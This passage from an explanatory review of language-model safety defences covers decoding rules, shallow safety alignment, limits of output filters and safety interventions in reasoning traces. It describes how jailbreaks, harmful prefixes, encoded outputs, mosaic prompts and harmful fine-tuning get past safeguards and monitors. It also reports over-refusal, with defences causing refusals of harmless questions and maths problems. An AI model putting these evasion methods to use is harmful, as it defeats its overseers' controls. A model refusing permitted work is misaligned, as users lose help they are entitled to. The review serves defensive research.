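The method also scores the finished replies and adjusts their weights to match. This corrects errors in the twist function if the group is large enough to contain good replies. The group may need to be large if the system samples its next tokens from the unmodified model, and generating ten replies takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one. Zhao and colleagues mostly demonstrate the method on other tasks, including drawing undesirable outputs for use in safety testing and training, so their work is stronger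 evidence for the mathematics than for how well the method would protect a chatbot.

Qiu and colleagues measured how much computation it takes to make replies safer by searching through partial replies. In one search method, increasing the number of branches from two to four lowered attack success from 78.1% to 56.2% but raised the computation from 122 to 320 trillion operations. In another, looking two steps ahead instead of none lowered attack success only from 90.6% to 87.5%. Most of the computation went to calling a guard model for each candidate.

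Saffron-1 trains the guard to score every possible next token in a single call, which reduces the compute needed for a wider search. But the training scores came from the guard's ratings of unfinished text, so the system learns how harmful a text looks after the next token rather than how likely it is to end safely.

### Why the first few tokens matter so much

SafeDecoding adjusts only the first two tokens of a reply, yet it stopped many attacks on Vicuna. Such a rule would achieve little if s varied equally at every step. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's replies, a weakness they call shallow safety alignment.

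The researchers first gave 330 harmful requests to base models, which had no safety training. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, and the base model of Google's Gemma to 85.4%. When the researchers made each reply begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models had learned from ordinary writing that a refusal usually follows such words.

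Safety training seems to use this shortcut. The safety-trained Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues also compared the next-token probabilities of the safety-trained and base models at each position in a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

A short calculation shows why training can stop there. The probability of a harmful answer h is

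P(h) = P(first token) · P(rest | first token)

If training reduces the first factor to zero, the product is zero, even if the second factor stays at 1. The model then scores perfectly on any test that lets it write its own opening. Ordinary training data does little to correct this, because people rarely write examples in which an assistant starts to give dangerous advice and then refuses.

The weakness appears when a reply has already begun badly. Qi and colleagues started Llama 2's replies with tokens of harmful text and counted how often the model continued in the same way. They repeated the test on a version they had trained further on a mix of ordinary instructions and 256 examples in which a harmful beginning is followed by a refusal.

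| Harmful tokens at the start | Llama 2 as released | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Five tokens raised harmful replies from almost none to 42.1%, and 35 more added only 15 percentage points. The further training removed most of this weakness but slightly lowered the model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

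In a shallowly trained model, refusal openings can therefore be used to approximate s with little computation. "I cannot" almost always leads to a safe ending and "Sure" often does not, so a rule that promotes the first over the second comes close to the exact rule at that step. Later in a harmful reply, the likely next tokens probably all lead to similar endings, so comparing them gives a rule little basis for choosing. Decoding settings can also weaken refusals. Qi and colleagues found that varying the sampling settings raised Llama 2's rate of harmful replies to 54.9%.

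This evidence concerns models from 2023 and 2024, but newer work suggests that the problem persists. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard training on preferred and rejected answers with a version that introduces the examples in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers, staged training suppressed the text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method, averaged over three models. Developers can evidently make safety training act more strongly on later tokens, but the standard method still leaves much room for improvement.

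A model may also recognise harm that it does not act on. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful and harmless replies become easier to tell apart from a network's internal state as the text grows longer. The difference is clearest when researchers insert the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn and read the state at that point. It is much fainter at the tokens of the reply itself. This helps to explain why a check partway through a reply, such as SafeProbing's, can succeed after the opening has failed. (In reasoning models, the early commitment may come in the thinking trace instead.)

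### Can an output filter catch everything?

Better estimates and deeper training would not settle who decides what is safe. Two theoretical papers argue that no filter on a model's output can decide this reliably in every case, even if a system could calculate all the probabilities exactly.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with computer code. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has a given kind of behaviour, so no filter can correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless ones. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. A filter could also avoid harmful code by rejecting every program it cannot verify, but it would then reject a great deal of harmless code.

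Their second argument also covers texts of limited length. It mainly assumes that the model can rewrite its output in any reversible code a user specifies, and that a filter must treat an encoded text as forbidden if the user can recover forbidden content from it. Suppose only four texts exist, two permitted and two forbidden, and a user may have a code that swaps each forbidden text for a permitted one. A permitted text doesn't reveal whether the user will read it literally or decode it, so a filter that must block anything that could carry forbidden content has to block all four. The general theorem is that such a filter must permit either everything or nothing.

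The conclusion depends heavily on the word "could", because the theorem gives a merely possible secret code the same weight as an actual one. A filter that works with probabilities can reasonably treat a bread recipe as harmless, since almost nobody has a code that turns it into something dangerous. Glukhov and colleagues concede that models make mistakes in following complicated instructions, though they expect tools such as code interpreters to reduce these mistakes. They add that attackers usually don't know exactly which texts a filter permits, so attackers can't design a code around those texts.

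An operator can also inspect the request. The theorem covers filters that check only the output, whereas Anthropic's newer weapons classifiers check both sides of an exchange. A filter could also refuse unreadable output, although this would block legitimate requests for encoded text. At the extreme, Glukhov and colleagues suggest allowing only a fixed list of approved outputs, which would be secure but would remove most of what makes a language model useful.

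#### The argument from cryptography

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from assumptions used in cryptography. Its main theorem concerns filters on prompts and assumes that they run much faster than the model. This is realistic, since an operator with a filter as powerful as the model might as well use it as the model. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long calculation to open. A model with enough time could open a puzzle and follow the instruction inside, while a faster filter could not distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

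Their theorem on output filters is that for every language model, there is a modified model and a standard of harm such that the modified model's outputs are harmful but no efficient filter can tell them from the original's. The theorem allows the filter to run for longer than the model, but neither can consult the standard of harm directly.

The theorems prove that troublesome models exist, which is much weaker than proving that nobody can filter the models in use today. Ball and colleagues describe the models in the main proof as contrived and deliberately pathological, but argue that attacks in cryptography that seemed equally artificial later caused real losses, citing a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency Ethereum that took more than $60 million. That is a good reason not to treat a filter as proof of safety, but it does not show how often a particular filter will fail.

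Ball and colleagues also concede that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore matters for answers whose harm appears only in their consequences, rather than for obvious cases such as slurs or plain instructions for a weapon. Their example is a long business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. Nobody can reliably label such an answer even when it is finished, so P(safe | y) is itself unreliable and a decoding rule has no sound target.

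The theorems also do not cover every method in this field. Ball and colleagues' output filter has access to the prompt and the answer, while a decoding rule also has access to the model's probabilities for unchosen tokens. A probe uses the network's internal activations. Ball and colleagues conclude that no filter outside the model's internals can ensure safety. If anything, this supports using probes, but it does not show that they would detect the models in the proofs.

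Testers found a few serious weaknesses even in Anthropic's narrowly targeted weapons classifiers, which is consistent with both papers. The theory gives good reason to expect that a general filter will sometimes fail, but it doesn't predict how often, so operators still need to measure the failure rate.

### Harmless parts that combine into harm

Even a filter that judged every answer perfectly would miss harm that no single answer contains. In what Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt, a person uses separate conversations to ask for pieces of information or code that are each useful and harmless alone, then combines them. Their example is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many of its functions also occur in ordinary programs.

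The exact rule offers no protection here because it conditions on the safety of one answer. When each answer is safe, s is 1 at every step, and the rule leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A stricter filter that blocked every possible component would have to refuse large parts of ordinary programming or chemistry.

This limit requires weaker assumptions than the theorems about codes and puzzles. It holds even if the model hides nothing and the filter makes no mistakes. The person must know which parts to ask for and how to combine them, although Glukhov and colleagues note that the model might supply some of that knowledge. The model adds less when a person already has more of the plan, so the danger is probably greatest for people who understand a project's structure but lack the skill to build its parts.

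Protection has to rely on information that a token-level rule doesn't have, such as an account's earlier requests. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating protection as a computer security problem, by controlling who may use a system and monitoring how they use it. These measures reduce privacy and convenience.

### Who controls the rule

All these methods depend on the person running the model to apply them. With an open-weight model, that person may be the one making the harmful request and can leave the decoding rule out.

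Safety training can also be undone. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, and after six small updates the share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. But undoing training at least requires data, computing time and some skill. It can also be made harder. After a full round of such fine-tuning, the share of harmful replies was 88.9% with the ordinary method and 4.6% with much tighter limits on changes to the first five tokens. That protection works only where a company fine-tunes the model on its own servers and can impose the limits, and the same condition applies to a decoding rule.

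## Why are decoding heuristics called less proactive than intervention in reasoning?

SafeDecoding, which works token by token, acts on the first words of an answer, but a reasoning model may have written several pages of thought by then. Decoding heuristics are therefore called less proactive than intervention in the thinking trace, where the model is supposed to work out its answer.

Researchers who favour earlier intervention contrast it with different things. *PASTABench* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, uses "proactive" for monitoring every step and contrasts this with refusing after the fact. *ReasoningGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts its method with defences that depend on costly fine-tuning and expert knowledge. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues,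 2026) names decoding heuristics, but criticises such defences because they are often brittle under jailbreaks and can harm reasoning when applied aggressively. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes passive defences, which inspect prompts or outputs, from active ones, which build safety into the model, and counts SafeDecoding as active.

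### Three meanings of "proactive"

A method can be proactive by acting earlier, by acting on the plan behind an answer instead of its wording, or by adapting to the request. Decoding heuristics vary a good deal in these respects.

| Method | Acts before harmful text exists | Changes the plan | Adapts to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Yes, for listed words only | No | No |
| Probability shifting | Yes | Sometimes, through the opening words | Yes, through the prefix |
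| Rollback | No, but it can act before the user sees the text | Only if it adds new text, such as a self-criticism | Yes, it waits for a warning |

A blocklist acts early, since it removes a word before the model can write it, but this helps little if the rule doesn't account for where the text is heading. Methods that check reasoning are meant to detect danger while it develops. For instance, *SFCoT* (2026) scores each thought as it appears instead of waiting for a harmful conclusion, although one of its three scores is itself based on words.

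Early action can also be premature. On *PASTABench*, the best of 16 models intervened at the right moment in only 40.74% of cases, and Gemini-2.5-Pro and QwQ-32B intervened too early more than 60% of the time. Many of the models relied on keywords, much as a blocklist does.

It is harder to change a model's plan with a decoding rule than by intervening in its reasoning. Blocking words leaves the plan intact. Promoting "Sorry" over "Sure" does change the plan in an ordinary chat model, because the opening largely commits the model to a refusal. But a reasoning model writes at least part of its plan in the trace, and a rule that covers only the answer does not change that part.

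Adapting to the request is where the charge is weakest. SSD already switches rules when its two models disagree, and *SafeThinker* (2026) adds a similar switch to SafeDecoding. At each step it takes the tokens that both models rank highly and computes the cosine similarity of their probabilities:

similarity = Σ pᵢp′ᵢ / (√Σ pᵢ² · √Σ p′ᵢ²)

If the main model assigns probabilities of 0.80 to "Sure" and 0.05 to "Sorry", and the expert assigns 0.60 and 0.25, the similarity is 0.95. If the expert instead assigns 0.10 and 0.75, the similarity falls to 0.19. The system combines the two models in the usual way when the similarity is above a threshold, and treats the step as a sign of an attack when it is below.

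Interventions in reasoning often insert the same words whatever the request. Kim and colleagues tested preset and tailored wording with SafeRemind, their method for inserting safety reminders into the trace, which adapts when it intervenes. Llama Guard 3 judged 53% of the unprotected model's replies to harmful requests safe. The figure rose to 68% with reminders that the model wrote for each request, and to 90% with preset reminders. The researchers found that the tailored reminders were often ambiguous in tone because the harmful request had influenced them.

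### The argument for acting on the trace

The case against decoding heuristics rests on four premises:

1. A reasoning model works out its answer in the trace.
2. Rules applied to the final answer come after that work.
3. Fixed rules applied to the trace suppress thought without guiding it.
4. Well-placed guidance in the trace changes what follows.

The *SafeChain* results on traces and answers fit the claim that models work out their answers in the trace. On StrongReject, 61% of unsafe traces led to unsafe answers, compared with 4% of safe traces. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the figures were 82% and 12%. This is only a correlation, since a request that easily misleads the model could make both the trace and the answer unsafe. Ghosal and colleagues intervened in the trace, allowing corrections only in the first few reasoning steps, and found that one to three steps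 were usually enough to make the rest of the reply safe. They conclude that a model forms its intent and overall plan early in the trace.

The model may even make its decision before it starts reasoning. Ri and colleagues found that turning thinking on left the safety label unchanged for 70–97% of prompts, and they argue that the trace largely rationalises a decision the model has already made. But an obviously harmful request may need no deliberation, so unchanged labels do not prove that thinking never matters. If Ri and colleagues are right about most requests, the trace is less central than the argument assumes.

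### Is the answer too late?

A decoding rule that applies only to the final answer can take effect thousands of tokens into a response. In *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025), a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 5,445 tokens on each problem in MATH-500, a mathematics test, and 15,214 on problems from a 2025 competition. If users can read the reasoning trace, they see any harmful content in it before the rule takes effect. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reasoning-model safety, therefore consider safety training that covers only outputs insufficient.

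*Chain of Risk* (2026) likewise argues for control at the reasoning stage, after scoring the traces and answers of fifteen models against twenty safety principles. Its method of steering the reasoning reduced the number of unsafe results by 10.8%, 41.9% and 30.5% on three small open models, so intervening at this stage does not always have a large effect.

If users see only the answer, acting late may cost little safety. Kim and colleagues placed safety reminders at different points in the output of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model:

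| Position of the reminder | Safe replies to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless XSTest questions | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| Prompt | 86% | 29.2% | 63.2% |
| Trace, always | 100% | 31.6% | 79.6% |
| Answer, always | 99% | 23.6% | 74.4% |
| Trace, at moments SafeRemind selects | 90% | 19.2% | 86.2% |

Waiting until the answer to intervene lowered safety by only one percentage point compared with always intervening in the reasoning trace. It hurt mathematics more, where the model refused 9.2% of the problems. Even so, a model can apparently reverse course after it finishes reasoning.

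These reminders add text, whereas most decoding rules change probabilities. Kim and colleagues also tested SAFEINFER, which combines a change to the network's activations with contrastive decoding. On the same model, it raised the share of safe replies only from 53% to 66% and reduced the MATH-500 score from 88.4% to 51.6%. Kim and colleagues attribute the weak protection to SAFEINFER ignoring the reasoning steps, and the lost accuracy to it directly changing the model's internal state. They did not test its two phases separately, so the decoding rule may not have caused the loss of accuracy.

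The safety result also depends on which model judges the replies. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge, SAFEINFER raised the share of safe replies to AdvBench requests from 71.0% to 86.7%. With Llama Guard 4 as the judge, the share fell from 77.9% to 55.6%. The comparison shows that a method built for ordinary chat models can do badly on reasoning models, but it does not show that timing is the cause.

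An operator can avoid the delay by applying decoding rules inside the trace, but there may be no safe candidate to select. Ghosal and colleagues used jailbreaks to test three models that reason about images as well as text, drawing up to 20 candidates for the next reasoning step. Even the safest candidate stayed below their safety threshold. When they first inserted "Wait, think safely", two candidates could be enough to find one that met the threshold.

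The arithmetic is the same as for rejection sampling. If only 1% of possible next steps are safe, 20 draws have an 18% chance of including at least one safe step. If an inserted phrase raises the share to 70%, two draws have a 91% chance.

### SafeChain's three fixed rules

The main test of fixed rules inside the trace comes from *SafeChain*, which compared three with a model's default behaviour:

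- ZeroThink inserts an empty trace, so the model must answer immediately.
- LessThink inserts one short thought, which ends "I can answer it without thinking much".
- MoreThink prevents the model from ending its trace. Each time the model tries to stop, the rule replaces the end marker and may add "Wait". It continues until it has done this ten times or the trace has reached 10,000 tokens.

None of these rules depends on the content of the request. The researchers applied them to six models that DeepSeek had derived from R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used 310 harmful requests from StrongReject and 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak. They judged the responses with Llama Guard, which had matched human labels on 88.2% of 272 trial responses, compared with 70.2% for a search for refusal phrases.

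The table shows the share of responses judged safe under greedy decoding.

| Model size | Test | Default | ZeroThink | LessThink | MoreThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | StrongReject | 19.2% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 31.0% |
| 7B | StrongReject | 36.4% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 42.2% |
| 8B | StrongReject | 46.6% | 99.7% | 98.1% | 61.3% |
| 14B | StrongReject | 42.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 73.2% |
| 32B | StrongReject | 50.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 76.4% |
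| 70B | StrongReject | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |
| 1.5B | WildJailbreak | 48.8% | 92.8% | 68.4% | 61.2% |
| 7B | WildJailbreak | 49.6% | 89.2% | 64.0% | 52.0% |
| 8B | WildJailbreak | 48.8% | 96.8% | 70.8% | 52.0% |
| 14B | WildJailbreak | 54.8% | 97.6% | 81.2% | 57.6% |
| 32B | WildJailbreak | 57.2% | 98.8% | 92.4% | 58.8% |
| 70B | WildJailbreak | 67.2% | 98.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |

All three rules improved on the default in every row, and ZeroThink did best or tied for best. MoreThink raised safety by an average of 20 percentage points on StrongReject but only 5 on WildJailbreak. Its benefit was also unreliable when the researchers drew five responses to each of 50 jailbreak prompts and required all five to be safe. By that standard, the 7B and 32B models did not improve, and the 14B model's score fell from 42% to 40%, a difference of one prompt.

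*SafeChain* attributes ZeroThink's success to safety behaviour the models already have, which it calls a strong instinct. Without a trace, a model cannot write unsafe thoughts that lead to an unsafe answer. For MoreThink, the paper hypothesises that a longer trace gives the model more opportunity to reconsider dangerous reasoning.

Part of ZeroThink's gain comes from how responses were scored. The researchers judged the trace and answer together, and an empty trace cannot be unsafe. On StrongReject, 22.4% of default responses had an unsafe trace but a safe answer, so deleting the trace would make them count as safe without improving the answers. That could account for up to about 22 points of the average gain of 57. On WildJailbreak, that share was only 8.1%, while the average gain was 41 points, so most of the improvement there must come from safer answers.

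The wording of LessThink may partly explain why it does worse than ZeroThink. Its inserted thought states that the model can answer, even when the request is harmful. The gap therefore does not show that even one sentence of thinking is dangerous.

These results support only half of the premise about fixed rules. ZeroThink and LessThink suppress thought, but MoreThink extends it. None of the three gives the model safety guidance, which may be why MoreThink does so little against jailbreaks. In Ghosal and colleagues' tests, "Wait, think again" did not bring the reasoning above the safety threshold, but "Wait, think safely" did.

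A fixed rule can supply guidance too, though its main drawback seems to be its effect on harmless requests. In Kim and colleagues' comparison of positions, always inserting a reminder in the trace was safer than choosing the moment (100% against 90%), but it lowered the mathematics score and led to more refusals of harmless questions. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with ReasoningGuard. A reminder at the very start of the trace protected about as well on most measures as one placed according to the model's attention pattern, but it produced many more false refusals.

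### What skipping thought costs

Both of the SafeChain test sets contain only harmful requests, so they cannot show what ZeroThink costs on ordinary work. *The Zero-Step Thinking* compared a DeepSeek model with and without its thinking trace:

| Test | Score with thinking | Score without | Tokens with thinking | Tokens without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.7% | 72.7% | 2,455 | 261 |
| MATH-500 | 83.8% | 68.6% | 5,445 | 1,411 |
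| AIME 2025 | 33.3% | 20.0% | 15,214 | 6,614 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 24.8% | 18.2% | 9,818 | 945 |

The losses on GSM8K and MATH-500 are the most informative. The drop on AIME, a mathematics competition, is only four of its 30 problems. On GPQA, where each question has four options, the model did no better than guessing even with its trace.

Much of this drawback comes from applying the rule to every request. An operator could use a guard model to select suspicious requests and apply ZeroThink only to those. Mathematics problems would then keep their reasoning traces unless the guard wrongly flagged them. This combination would adapt to the request even though ZeroThink itself is fixed, but its safety would depend on how well the guard recognised disguised requests.

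### Deciding before the trace begins

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar diagnosis in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They compared DeepSeek-R1 models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters with thinking on and off, measuring safety on WildJailbreak and reasoning on AIME 2024. The models were far safer with thinking off, and the researchers concluded that safety declines only once thinking is enabled. The three models in the SafeChain tests also became safer on WildJailbreak when ZeroThink removed their traces, although the 7B model scored 89.2%, so some of its responses were still unsafe.

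Instead of removing the trace, Chen and colleagues train the model to make its safety decision first. Their method, PreSafe, starts by recording which requests a safe model refuses, and that model can be the same one with thinking off. A small classifier learns to predict those refusals. The researchers then attach a simple extra layer to the reasoning model, which estimates the chance of refusal from the model's internal state before it writes any thought. Training reduces the total loss

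L = L(task) + λ · L(align)

The first term teaches the model to answer harmless requests with a trace and refuse harmful ones without one. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises any difference between the extra layer's estimate and the classifier's. This pushes the model to represent the danger in a request before it starts thinking. The researchers discard the classifier and the extra layer after training, so neither slows the finished model.

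Across six reasoning models, PreSafe reduced attack success from 51.2–64.4% to 14.0–24.8% on WildJailbreak and from 26.0–67.0% to 2.9–7.1% on StrongReject. The second term in the loss mattered most against disguised requests. For the 7B DeepSeek model, removing it raised attack success from 5.4% to 11.2% on StrongReject, but from 18.8% to 53.6% on WildJailbreak. Training the model to copy the token probabilities it produced with thinking off helped much less than PreSafe.

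The models kept their ability to reason, scoring close to the originals on three tests. The effect on false refusals was mixed. On 500 ordinary instructions, the refusal rate rose from 4.0% to 11.4% for the 7B DeepSeek model but fell from 16.8% to 10.4% for Qwen3-4B. The original Qwen3-4B's rate is surprisingly high, so the measure may count some replies that are not really refusals.

PreSafe changes the model's weights, so it is not a decoding heuristic, but it still complicates the argument for steering the reasoning trace. If being proactive means acting early, a decision made before reasoning begins is more proactive than a correction made during it. ZeroThink, a very simple decoding rule, also acts before any reasoning.

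### Where decoding ends and reasoning begins

Many methods are both decoding heuristics and reasoning-time interventions, although the argument compares the two as separate kinds of method. ZeroThink changes which tokens the model produces inside the trace, without changing the model's weights. SafeRemind inserts reminders into the trace when the model becomes unusually certain of its next token, yet Kim and colleagues call it a decoding-time defence. Wang and colleagues' category "Safe Decoding for Reasoning" includes both SafeChain's three rules and Thinking Intervention, a method that inserts guidance into the reasoning.

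Even changes to a network's internal state can work through token choice. In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) learned a "safety direction" by comparing safe and unsafe traces. They added it to the model's internal state only once, at one of the first five positions in the trace. On three DeepSeek models, the safety gains were concentrated in the opening tokens.

At one of these positions, about 98% of the net gain came from changing the next token, because the model continued differently once the new token was in the prefix. A decoding rule that chose the same token should therefore have nearly the same effect there, but it would still need a way to find that token. Zhang and colleagues used the model's internal state to find it.

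## How is a model's reasoning steered towards safety?

A reasoning model's answer is conditioned on its thinking trace, so an operator can change the answer by inserting a few words into the trace and letting the model continue. The model processes the inserted words exactly as it processes its own. The main methods differ in when they insert text. Some open every trace with a fixed sentence. Others insert text after the model restates the request, becomes confident about its next word, or writes something that a guard model rejects.

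Decoding rules designed for ordinary chat models tend to act at the wrong moment in reasoning models. *ReasoningGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied SafeDecoding to two small DeepSeek-R1 models. Averaged over six tests, the share of harmful answers fell only from 46.4% to 37.7% on the 7-billion-parameter model and stayed at 41.8% on the 8-billion one. SafeDecoding changes the first two tokens of the output, which these models use to start restating the question.

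### Opening the trace with a fixed sentence

Researchers first inserted text into a model's reasoning to test whether that reasoning determined the answer. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) instead uses insertion to control the model, an approach it calls Thinking Intervention. For safety, the inserted text is a sentence at the start of the reasoning, "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant." The paper reports that Thinking Intervention makes models safer, better at following instructions, and better at putting an operator's instructions above conflicting ones.

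SafePath, which Jeung, Yoon and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the eight-token phrase "Let's think about safety first". Its zero-shot version, which needs no training, places the phrase directly after the marker that opens the reasoning trace. Neither version has a trigger, so the phrase appears whether or not the request is harmful.

The choice of inserted sentence greatly affects how safe the answers are. Wang and colleagues inserted different sentences into the 8B model's reasoning traces and had GPT-4o rate its answers to harmful requests from 1 (safe) to 5 (extremely harmful). The average was 2.60 with no inserted sentence, 2.10 with SafePath's and 1.28 with Thinking Intervention's. A remark about a good restaurant nearby lowered it to 1.78, so an interruption can apparently help even when it has nothing to do with safety. But inserting "Abrakadabra!" had no effect.

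SafePath's phrase may be weak because it names a topic without committing the model to anything. In an example from Ghosal and colleagues, the request asked how to carry out drug trafficking "securely". The reasoning trace opened with the phrase, and the model called trafficking a serious crime but then turned to the steps for doing it securely. Because the request itself asked about security, the phrase fitted the harmful task as well as it would have fitted a refusal.

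### After the model has restated the request

A model usually begins its reasoning trace by paraphrasing the request. According to Wang and colleagues, models often recognise a harmful request at this stage but still write harmful content later. Their method, ReasoningGuard, inserts a reflection between these two points.

The method finds the boundary from attention, the set of weights that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. A few tokens, called attention sinks, receive far more attention than their meaning would explain. The researchers found that in a trace these tokens often mark the end of the restatement. For each token j in a short window, the method computes

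āⱼ = 1/(H · Z) · Σₕ Σᵢ Aₕ[i, j]

where Aₕ[i, j] is the attention that token i pays to token j in attention head h of the network's last layer. The sums run over all H heads and the Z later tokens in the window. If one token receives weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 from the three tokens after it, its average is 0.5. If the next token receives only 0.1 and 0.2, its average is 0.15, so the method inserts the reflection after the first.

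The reflection begins "Wait, I should be a responsible AI" and ends "So, should I even be answering this?" The window covers at most the first 25 tokens of the trace, so the reflection always comes early. The attention pattern determines only where the reflection goes, so every request receives one, including harmless requests.

The reflection's placement still affects safety. On SorryBench, a set of unsafe requests, the 8B model complied with 45% of requests when the reflection followed the first sentence of the trace, 24% when it opened the trace, and 16% when attention determined its position.

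One reflection does not settle what the model writes next. In a printed example about poisoning someone, the researchers drew ten continuations after the same reflection, and five scored 4 or 5 for harm. ReasoningGuard therefore draws ten continuations each time and ranks them by how much attention they pay to the inserted words:

score = (1/B) · Σₜ γₜ · aₜ

Here B is the number of tokens in the scored stretch, aₜ is the average attention that token t pays to the reflection, and γₜ is a weight that grows with t. A continuation scores well if its later tokens still attend to the reflection. The method keeps the highest-scoring continuation, and the model continues from it. In the researchers' tests, high-scoring text was almost always harmless, while low-scoring text could be harmless or harmful. Ranking may therefore discard harmless continuations, but it seldom selects a harmful one.

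Scoring ten continuations of up to 25 tokens each adds at most about 250 tokens. On harmful requests to the 8B model, the time per token rose by 9%, but the average number of tokens fell from 1,019 to 791, presumably because refusals are short. The number of tokens would not fall in this way for harmless requests that need a full answer.

### When the model becomes confident

Kim and colleagues used the model's probabilities to look for the right moment to steer its reasoning. They collected 87 traces that the 7B DeepSeek model wrote in response to harmful requests, and used GPT-4.1 to label each paragraph. Paragraphs in which the model questioned whether the request was acceptable made up 15% of the traces that led to safe answers and 4% of those that led to unsafe ones.

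The researchers then measured the entropy just before each paragraph. Entropy describes how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p · log p

With natural logarithms, entropy is 0.67 for two candidates with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and 0.33 for two with 90% and 10%. Entropy averaged 1.30 before the questioning paragraphs and between 1.45 and 1.55 before the other types. Kim and colleagues interpret low entropy as a sign that the model has committed to a line of thought, and they place their reminder there.

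SafeRemind computes the entropy after each line break in the reasoning trace. By default, it inserts a reminder of about 70 words only once, the first time the entropy is below 0.5. The reminder opens with "Wait, is this request potentially harmful?" and lists 14 kinds of content, from violent crimes to fake news, to which the model "must not respond". It ends with a warning that a disclaimer may not be enough.

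The evidence for this trigger is weak. Paragraphs of self-questioning often open with a stock word such as "Wait", which would lower the entropy because it is easy to predict. The threshold of 0.5 is also far below every average that the researchers measured. They acknowledge that confidence is not a sign of danger, and a model can be just as confident during arithmetic. In effect, SafeRemind adds a reminder when it might influence the model, without checking whether the request needs one.

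The reminder works well on most of the models tested. On HarmBench, the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 judged unsafe fell from 55.0% to 9.5% on the 7B DeepSeek model, from 35.5% to 0% on the 32B version, and from 21.5% to 1.5% on QwQ-32B. It fell only from 21.5% to 15.5% on AM-Thinking-v1, another 32B model. Under four published jailbreaks, 3% to 12% of the 7B model's answers were unsafe with the reminder, compared with 32% to 56% without it. The attackers built their prompts against the unprotected model, so the test does not cover attacks designed to get past the reminder.

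Using Llama Guard 3 as the judge may favour the method a little, because the 14 kinds of content in the reminder closely match the 14 categories that Llama Guard 3 uses to decide what is unsafe. The gains were also large when measured with Llama Guard 4 or by searching for refusal phrases.

An operator can make SafeRemind stricter by raising the entropy threshold or allowing more reminders. In the researchers' tests, raising the threshold improved safety slightly but increased refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 19.2% to as much as 27.2%. Allowing four reminders instead of one raised the share of safe answers on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, from 90% to 97%, but also raised false refusals to 24.4%.

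### When a guard objects

SafeThink, which Ghosal and colleagues built for models that reason about images as well as text, intervenes only when a guard model finds a problem in the reasoning trace. After each reasoning step, Llama Guard 3 scores the trace so far on a scale adjusted to run from −1 to 1. If the score is at least 0, the system keeps the step. Otherwise, it discards the step, inserts "Wait, think safely", and draws new candidates for it.

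The researchers did not write the phrase by hand. They showed GPT-4 a number of unsafe traces and asked for corrections of one to five tokens, then compared the suggestions on two measures. One was how safe the next steps became. The other was how far the phrase shifted the model's usual behaviour, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p · log(p / q)

where p is the probability of a next step with the phrase and q its probability without it. "Wait, think safely" gave the safest steps with a small shift.

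The shift cannot be small in every case, however. Take the earlier case in which an inserted phrase raises the share of safe next steps from 1% to 70%. The divergence is then at least

0.7 · log(0.7 / 0.01) + 0.3 · log(0.3 / 0.99) ≈ 2.6

whatever the wording. By comparison, a phrase that moved the share from 90% to 95% could have a divergence as low as 0.02. When an attack has made safe steps rare, any phrase that works must change the model's behaviour a great deal. Ordinary tasks are protected mainly because the guard stays silent and the system inserts nothing.

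The guard's threshold therefore matters. When Ghosal and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.3, safety improved little, but the stricter guard began to interrupt harmless reasoning, so accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, fell from 65.0% to 61.4% on one model and from 64.7% to 60.5% on another.

At the default threshold, attack success fell from 63.3% to 5.7% for LlamaV-o1 on the JailbreakV-28K test, and from 69.1% to 5.7% for R1-Onevision on Hades, which hides harmful requests in images. The measure is strict because the researchers drew three replies to each attack and counted the attack as successful if GPT-4 found harmful content in the trace or answer of any of them. Replacing Llama Guard 3 with Qwen3Guard gave similar results. However, the researchers chose their phrase using 500 held-out samples from the same four attack collections they used for testing, so it may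 work less well against unfamiliar attacks.

### One harmless request

To see how a fixed opening differs from a triggered reminder, suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen program.

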